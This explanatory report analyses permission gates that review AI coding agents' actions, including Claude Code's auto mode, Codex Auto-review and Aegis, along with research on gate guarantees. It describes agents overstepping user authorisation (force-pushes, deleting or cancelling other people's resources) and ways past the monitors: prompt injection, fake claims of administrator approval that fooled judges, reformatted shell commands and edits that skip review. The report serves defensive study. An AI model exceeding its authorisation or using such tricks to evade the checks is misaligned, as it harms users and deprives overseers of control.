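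Anthropic adapted this example from its internal log of agents' mistakes. In another example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic tuned the classifier to mistakes like these, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user wanted or misjudges what an action will affect. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

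### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent has issued. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier commands from this input.

It removes the explanations because the agent might use them to persuade the classifier to approve a harmful command, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the results because they may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, which could mislead the classifier directly. The classifier can often judge a command without the results, since sending passwords to an unknown website is suspicious whatever prompted it. A separate check scans the results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

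Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Without the results that Claude Code removed, the classifier can't always check what a command refers to. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the evidence that job 123 belongs to the user may be in those results. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that Claude Code checks for itself, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes to the code and whether an upload's destination is public.

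An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it would appear authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the second agent starts and reviews the work when that agent finishes. If the classifier finds a problem in this final review, the first agent still receives the result, with a warning.

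### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the user can approve the blocked action by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, to approve a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, the user has to name the branch as well as the force-push. Each approval normally covers one action.

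Users can also forbid an action in a message, for instance by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check and treats such a message as a reason to block. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and if it drops the message, the classifier no longer receives it. Users who need certainty can write a fixed rule, which does not depend on the conversation.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to ask, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. At launch, it ended the run instead.

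False blocks do much less harm when the agent can continue after them. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, the rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block, which would end the session if every block stopped the run. But an agent that continues can also keep trying, and the classifier may miss one of the later attempts.

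Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier gives no verdict, for example because its check times out. Edits inside the project run even when the classifier isn't working, because it doesn't review them.

### What Anthropic measured in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

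| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 reverses about 95% of the false blocks from stage 1, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that stage 1 caught. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, stage 2 is worthwhile by Elkan's rule as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. At the same base rate, 17% of the blocks after both stages would be justified, compared with 1% after stage 1 alone.

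Anthropic knows the false-intervention rate much more precisely than the miss rate. The false-intervention rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate was 17%, or about nine of 52 overeager actions, with an interval of about 8% to 30%. Narrowing that interval to three percentage points on either side would take about 600 overeager actions, which are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. It therefore omits any that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

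In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then force-push, overwriting the shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version that did more good than harm.

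Customers' records of denials don't measure how often the classifier is right. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false blocks alone would produce the same figure if a typical session contained 26 reviewed actions, none of them dangerous.

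### Requests that leave the limits unclear

The first independent test found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. The tasks involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones (95% interval, 74% to 87%).

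Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, gives the overall counts, and the rest of the table is calculated from those counts and the published percentages.

| | Dangerous actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
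| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Even a perfect classifier would have missed 51 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 36%. The problem was worst in the file deletion tasks, where the agent often couldn't find the usual command and instead edited the file that recorded the system's state. Anthropic lets such edits through because users can review them later, which is reasonable for ordinary source code but not for a file that controls a running service. How often this matters depends on how many projects contain such files.

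Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block gave practically no information about whether an action was dangerous.

The 17% and 70% miss rates can both be right because they describe different actions. Anthropic's set contains 52 actions that somebody had recognised as going too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and a language model labelled the resulting actions, with some human checking. If 10% of the dangerous actions in ordinary work were like Ji and colleagues' and the rest were like Anthropic's, the classifier would miss about 22% of those it reviewed. If half were like Ji and colleagues', it would miss about 44%.

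*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a second independent test, which ran the same 128 tasks on recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's gate missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Each gate judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the gates.

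Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. A careful person who knew only the request could have made the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that specified the permitted owner, environment and part of the system. When they resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. When the three agents redid the tasks from the start with the added sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the sentences from the answer key, while a real user has to think of the relevant rules beforehand.

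The missing results also mattered more once the rules were stated. When nine models were given the same test, with the rules but not the results of earlier commands, they still missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, because a job number doesn't reveal who owns the job. With the results, they missed 4%. Withholding results, as Anthropic does to protect against prompt injection, therefore makes some out-of-scope commands harder to catch.

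The classifier is also inconsistent. When tested three times on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier reduced misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer in stage 2 and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. The change also increased false blocks from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

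### Testers against the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Turan had to assume a decline like this to simulate a tired reviewer. Here the decline was measured, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

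Combining the classifier with the testers would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have caught 89.6% instead of 89%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A command that is hard for one reviewer tends to be hard for the other, and the same is true of inputs to different programs in a reactor trip system.

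Several features of the study probably favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. The commands were clearly dangerous and did not arise from the agent's work, which makes them easier to classify than an action slightly beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

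Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping. Still, the difference is large. If programmers on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, well below the classifier's 89%. The classifier is very likely the better gate for obvious dangers. The study doesn't establish that for ambiguous requests, where the classifier does much worse, and Yang and colleagues did not test people on the ambiguous requests they used.

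Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is a better solution, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 or higher meant serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

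These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them involving serious harm, and the systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 sessions in total in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Auto mode could plausibly have more harmless sessions flagged, because its sessions run longer and may include dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked.

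Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. Anthropic could largely avoid both problems by assigning the mode at random and counting harm across all sessions. Without that, the comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but adds little to the evidence from the experiment with testers.

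### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never received. Of these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier.

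Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, so by the 3/p rule the results support only the claim that fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios would succeed. If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound would be about 0.4%.

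Most of this resistance to attacks also comes from the models rather than the gate. With permission checks switched off, on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's gate, an automatic reviewer that reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% with full access to 5.8%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer after the test.

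Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. Later that month, an outside researcher got past auto mode in a small number of trials, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

### Codex and Aegis

OpenAI's Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can normally edit only certain folders and has no network access. When the agent needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent called Auto-review decides whether to allow it.

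Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but they went to Auto-review instead, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier commands and the agent's messages to the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it can also look things up itself, but rarely does. This access lets it check who owns a job, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the results. Codex interrupts the agent's work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

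More information did not prevent misses in the test by Yang and colleagues, because the reviewer sometimes approves actions despite recognising problems with them. Even with explicit rules, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, mostly because they were small or reversible. Auto-review has the same kind of coverage gap as auto mode, because it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. The sandbox stops the agent from sending data out without review, but not from damaging the files it is allowed to edit.

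*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, an open-source gate that mostly uses fixed rules. The gate extracts all the text from a tool call, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and checks it against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. If a call is too deeply nested to extract completely, Aegis treats it as suspicious. The whole check typically adds 8.3 milliseconds.

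| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it decides | Language model | Language model | Fixed patterns and policies |
| What skips review | Reading, and most edits inside the project | Permitted actions inside the sandbox | Calls made outside the software it monitors |
| Misses in the developers' tests | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | None of 48 known attacks |
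| False interventions | 0.4% of 10,000 actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 1.2% of 500 harmless calls |

The miss rates in the table are not comparable, because each developer tested different dangerous actions. The perfect score for Aegis is the least informative, because Yuan and colleagues took the 48 attacks from well-documented techniques, which the patterns are designed to recognise. They acknowledge that new variants may get through. In the 0.9% figure for Auto-review, a denial counts as false whenever a user had approved the request, but tired users also approve requests they should refuse.

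All six false interventions by Aegis involved legitimate database queries that contained the word OR, which also appears in a common type of attack. An engineer can find and correct such an error much more easily in a rule than in a language model. But a fixed pattern can't determine whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" covers the branches on a shared server. Aegis can hold doubtful commands for a person to review, but doing so often brings back approval fatigue.

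### Auto mode in December 2026

Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another mode. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps. In current versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations can switch it off, and those with special settings for health data start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. During an unattended run in manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval but wasn't approved in advance.

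The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the March figures describe an older gate. That gate missed 17% of overeager actions in real sessions, and the August results do not update this figure. The 54% figure from Yang and colleagues is more recent but comes from only 24 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The testers' 13.6% is weaker evidence against this advice than it seems, because someone reviewing a few important commands on a system they know is in a very different position from a paid tester clicking through dozens of routine ones.

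## Guarantees for gates on software agents: a 2026 theory and its experiments

The measured miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode depends heavily on which dangerous actions the testers use. A developer would rather have a guarantee that holds whatever the agent proposes, or at least one with a known error rate. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray works out mathematically when a gate can offer either.

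Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user under three rules:

- It must never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

A gate can check the daily cap and the revocation against exact records. Deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, so for that rule the gate needs a judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

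### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

To enforce the daily cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the cap is $500 and Alice has already received $420 today, the gate allows a transfer of $80 and blocks one of $81. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because otherwise the agent could get a new allowance by giving the wrong day.

Ray asks which rules a gate can enforce while blocking every violation and never interfering with a run that complies. The gate has to decide before each action, since nobody can recall a payment or a sent email. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements only for rules whose violations always happen at a definite point that the gate can recognise from its records. The daily cap qualifies, because the violation is the transfer that takes the total above the cap.

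"Every payment is eventually confirmed" does not qualify. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment that nobody has confirmed yet:

- If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the gate has let a violation through.
- If the gate blocks the payment and the confirmation would have come, the gate has interfered with a compliant run.

The gate has the same information in both cases, so it can't decide both correctly. Waiting doesn't help it detect a violation either, because a confirmation could always arrive later. A system could enforce the rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives, but only if the payment can wait.

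A designer can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce, such as "never pay without an earlier confirmation" or "never make a second payment while the first is unconfirmed". Both have a definite point of violation, and the latter limits the possible harm to one unconfirmed payment.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested exact rules on agents at simulated retail, airline and telecom service desks. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that their gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. Many of the rules concern earlier events, such as the rule that the agent must look up a booking before cancelling it. Agents running on five language models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it.

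The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when the gate only refused forbidden calls. When the gate also returned the rule the call had broken and a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

These rules covered only the part of the written policy that a program could check. A language model that reviewed the runs against the whole policy flagged 9.7% of those without the gate and still flagged 6.5% of those with the gate and its hints. Some of those flags were mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the researchers had not turned into rules.

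Exact enforcement can also block much legitimate work if the rules are too strict. In a separate test with deliberate attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many tasks required changing data.

### The best trade-off for a fallible judge

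For the rule about personal information, suppose a judge gives each email a low, medium or high risk score. The figures in this table are invented.

| Score | Emails that break the rule | Emails that comply |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% |
| Medium | 25% | 18% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it catches 70% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of compliant emails. Blocking emails with medium scores as well catches another 25% of violations but wrongly blocks another 18% of compliant emails. The gate then has a miss rate of 5% and a false-intervention rate of 20%.

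No other way of using these scores gives a 5% miss rate with fewer false blocks, because the gate first blocks the scores that catch the most violations per false block. For a result in between, the gate could block medium scores half the time at random, which gives a miss rate of 17.5% and a false-intervention rate of 11%. Statisticians have known since 1933 that this method gives the best possible trade-off, and Ray applies their result to gates. Elkan's cost threshold helps a designer choose a point on the trade-off curve but can't improve the curve.

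Combining several judges' scores may work better than using one, because the other scores add information. But without new information, no threshold or ensemble can beat the best possible rule for the text that all the judges receive.

New information also helps only if the judge can use it. Ray showed judges two identically worded versions of each of 123 tool calls. The instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, which gave it no authority, in the other. A judge that received only the call could not have told the versions apart. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored both versions equally in the rest.

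Some gates instead measure how much outside text influenced the agent's action. This can be misleading because legitimate actions can also depend on outside text. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent has to look up Alice's account number, so a tool's output influences the payment, as would an attacker's instruction to pay Mallory.

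The researchers built 24 matched cases of this kind. On average, the score changed more when a detail such as the account number was moved from the user's message to a tool's output than when the action was made unauthorised. A threshold that flagged none of the legitimate actions missed most of the unauthorised ones. Comparing the recipient with the user's request would give the gate more relevant information.

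### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The trade-off curve describes a single decision, but an agent may respond to a block by proposing something else. Ray shows why this matters with two systems in which an agent acts twice:

- In both systems, the first action breaks a rule with probability q. The judge gives every action the same score, so it can't help.
- If the gate allows the first action, the second is harmless in both systems.
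- If the gate blocks the first action, the second is harmless in system A, but in system B it breaks a rule with probability r.

Without a gate, the two systems produce identical records. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first action in both. In system A it can then allow the second, but in system B it has to block that too. The expected number of compliant actions it blocks is

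A: 1 − q

B: (1 − q) + (1 − r).

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is 0.9 in system A and 1.4 in system B. A developer can't tell which system they have from ungated runs, however many they record.

Ray extends Elkan's rule to include these later effects. Let p be the probability that the current action breaks a rule, λ the cost of a miss, w the cost of a false block and Γ the extra later cost expected from blocking the action rather than allowing it. The gate should block when

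λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

The left side is the immediate benefit of blocking. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (w + Γ) / (w + λ).

If Γ is zero, this is Elkan's threshold, which is about 0.1% for w = 1 and λ = 1,000. Suppose that a blocked agent tries another dangerous action 20% of the time, as an agent in auto mode might, and that the gate misses 10% of those attempts. Ignoring later false blocks, Γ is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20, and the threshold rises to about 2.1%. If a block tends to send the agent back to a safe plan, Γ can be negative, and the gate should block at a lower probability.

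The best gate may also need to remember what it blocked. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, after a block, the second action always has the same score, but it breaks a rule 60% of the time if the blocked action had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one. With violations allowed in at most 5% of runs, the best gate with a memory of the first score made 0.55 false blocks per run, compared with 1.14 for the best gate with one fixed threshold.

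Recorded runs are still adequate for testing a gate that ends the run at the first block. *SafeMCP* (2026) points out that the agent has no chance to respond in this case, so the gate's effect is the same as cutting the recording short. If the agent can continue after a block, developers have to test the gate in live runs.

### What happened in 949 live episodes

Ray ran a small agent through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent carries out a user's task while an attacker's instructions are hidden in the data. Each episode ran without a gate and with each of two gates. One gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a low blocking threshold, and the other used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold.

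| | No gate | 3-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The reduction in successful attacks with the 7-billion-parameter judge was small enough that it could be due to chance. Since the two judges had different thresholds, the results don't show that the smaller model is better at detecting attacks.

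The 3-billion gate prevented 41 attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about 70, so it was worthwhile if a successful attack was at least 1.7 times as bad as a failed task. But every episode contained an attack. If only one session in 100 did, and the gate caused the same share of tasks to fail in the others, a successful attack would have to be about 170 times as bad as a failed task for the gate to be worthwhile. The gate could well cause that many failures in sessions without attacks. In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the 3-billion gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

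Ray reran 389 episodes to compare individual outcomes. The 3-billion gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate. For the 7-billion gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the new successes as proof that blocking can steer an agent into an attack. That is plausible, but some may be random variation, since even without a gate the number of successful attacks in these episodes changed from 45 in the first run to 38 in the rerun. Running the ungated agent twice and comparing the results episode by episode would show how much of the difference is chance.

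The gate's message can also affect what the agent does next. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that ending the run when a gate detected an attack made agents safer but noticeably reduced the share of legitimate tasks they completed. Returning an explanation and letting them continue improved both safety and task completion. In the service-desk tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents made 983 blocked calls when the gate gave no reason and 719 when it did. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action for 9.1% of refused actions when given a reason, compared with 5.5% when not.

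### A certificate for the miss rate

A developer may want to promise that at most a share δ of runs will contain a missed violation. If a run has at most H actions, keeping the miss rate for each action at or below δ/H is enough, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances for the individual actions, which is at most H × δ/H = δ. Unlike the formula for how misses add up, this bound doesn't require the actions to be independent. For a limit of 10% of runs, with at most 20 actions per run, each action's miss rate can be at most 0.5%.

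Ray sets the threshold with a method called conformal calibration:

- Collect n actions that are known to break the rule, and have the judge score each one.
- Arrange the scores from lowest to highest.
- Calculate (n + 1) × δ/H, round it down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
- Block every action that scores at least that much.

If a new violation comes from the same population as the sample, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the sorted scores. The gate misses the violation only if its score falls in one of the first k positions, so the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. With 199 examples and a target of 5% for a single action, k is 10, and the gate uses the tenth-lowest score.

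If there are too few examples of violations, k is zero and the gate can meet the target only by blocking every action. To avoid this, the developer needs at least H/δ − 1 examples. For a target of 5%, that is 19 for a single action and 399 for a run of 20 actions.

This happened to all 23 judges that Ray tested with δ = 0.05. The test set had 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, and Ray used half of it at a time for calibration. Each half contained only 17 or 18 attackers' goals, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. With δ = 0.10, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. Those figures are weak evidence of how the judges would perform in real use, because the judges received only short instructions, without the tool calls or history that would normally accompany them.

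Violations from real use are hard to collect. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 overeager actions, and the lowest miss rate a sample of that size could guarantee is 1/53, or about 1.9%. For runs of 20 actions, that would guarantee only that at most 38% contain a miss. This limit holds even if every action is dangerous, so it doesn't require an estimate of how rare dangerous actions are. If they are rare, the real risk will be much lower.

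Ray's guarantee is also an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold whose miss rate exceeds the target. A guarantee that holds with 95% confidence needs about three times as many examples, as in the 3/p rule for reactor tests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) estimates that certifying a 1% limit for fields containing credentials, such as passwords, would take about 300 examples. Only about 91 were available, enough to certify a limit of roughly 3%.

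The developer does not need to divide δ by H if they calibrate on whole runs instead of individual actions. The calibration sample must then consist of complete runs that resemble those in real use, including in how the agent responds when the gate blocks it.

### When the world changes after the check

A correct decision can become wrong before the action takes effect. While an agent is planning, people and other programs may change a record it has already read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that defences for agents often assume nothing changes between tool calls.

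Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied "commit guards", gates that check whether an action is still safe at the moment it changes the data. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to put it into use. If another program then marks the validation as failed, the agent should not go ahead, but if the program only updates an audit field, the action is still safe. Both changes raise the record's version number from 17 to 18, so the number alone doesn't distinguish them.

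The researchers created dangerous and harmless changes for 16 operations, including restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. They ran the operations on a real database and introduced each change just before the action took effect, or between the check and the action if these were separate. The table shows the results for 1,600 dangerous and 1,600 harmless changes per policy.

| Policy | Dangerous changes missed | Harmless changes blocked |
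|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% |
| Check the safety conditions, then write separately | 100% | 0% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Check the safety conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |
| Check permission in another system, then the other conditions as part of the write | 20% | 0% |

Two standard kinds of database transaction also made no errors of either type. They took about three times as long as checking the conditions within the write, but typically still less than a millisecond.

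The version check blocked 80% of the harmless changes because the test was designed so that four fifths of them altered the record itself. The check blocked all of those and none of the others. In practice, the rate depends on how often harmless changes alter the record.

The separate check failed every time because the researchers always timed the change to fall between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, unsafe writes occurred in at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check, compared with up to 66% with no check. A separate check is therefore much better than no check if the gap between the check and the write is short, unless an attacker can choose when to make the change.

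Checking the conditions within the write gave a perfect score only for dangers that the conditions covered. The researchers added five that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read the record, and this guard missed all five in every trial. The version check caught three because they changed the record, so it gives some protection against dangers that nobody has listed. Both guards missed the other two, a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete and a quota that had run out, because that information was in other tables.

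Making the deletion command search for references worked if the other program had finished saving its reference, but not if the two operations overlapped. The researchers solved this by making both programs lock the file's record before continuing.

A version check also depends on where the guard gets the version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models. When the guard used the number the agent wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. When it used the number the surrounding software recorded as the agent read the data, none did. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 by mistake. If a dangerous change then raises the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the action through.

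The study also measured how agents responded after a guard blocked an action that had become unsafe.

| What the agent received | Proposed the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| A notice that the version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A notice that a safety condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

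### Assumptions that real deployments break

Ray's certificate applies only if violations in use come from the same population as the calibration sample. Changing only the format of an action can break this assumption. Tests of gates usually present actions as structured tool calls, while coding agents often write shell commands. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote the same actions as shell commands and tested five specialised gates on AgentDojo. False-intervention rates rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the gates and did not change for the fifth, *StepGuard*.

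A gate that blocks more can still meet a guarantee about misses, though it may become too annoying to use. A smaller gate became about five points more permissive, which could break the guarantee. Converting the commands back to the standard format before the check removed the effect in these tests, but developers can't prepare a converter for every format an agent might use.

Each action the agent takes, and each block, also affects which actions it proposes next, so later proposals may not resemble the sample. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists guarantees under these conditions as an open problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, propose a certificate that updates as results come in and remains valid at every step. It relies on assumptions about how the model changes and how risk varies with the score. They designed it for models trained on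 tasks whose answers a program can check, but often no program can check whether an email revealed something private.

Attackers can make dangerous actions look safe by changing the text the judge receives. Ray proves that if such changes can raise the miss rate by up to η per action, the limit on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + Hη. In Ray's experiment, adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rates of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

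Exact rules don't depend on a calibration sample, and a false claim of approval has no effect on a spending cap. But the rules require accurate records and a gate that checks every relevant action. If the assistant could also pay through a banking website that the gate didn't monitor, it could exceed the daily cap even though the gate worked perfectly. Similarly, a guarantee for auto mode's classifier wouldn't cover the file edits that skip it.
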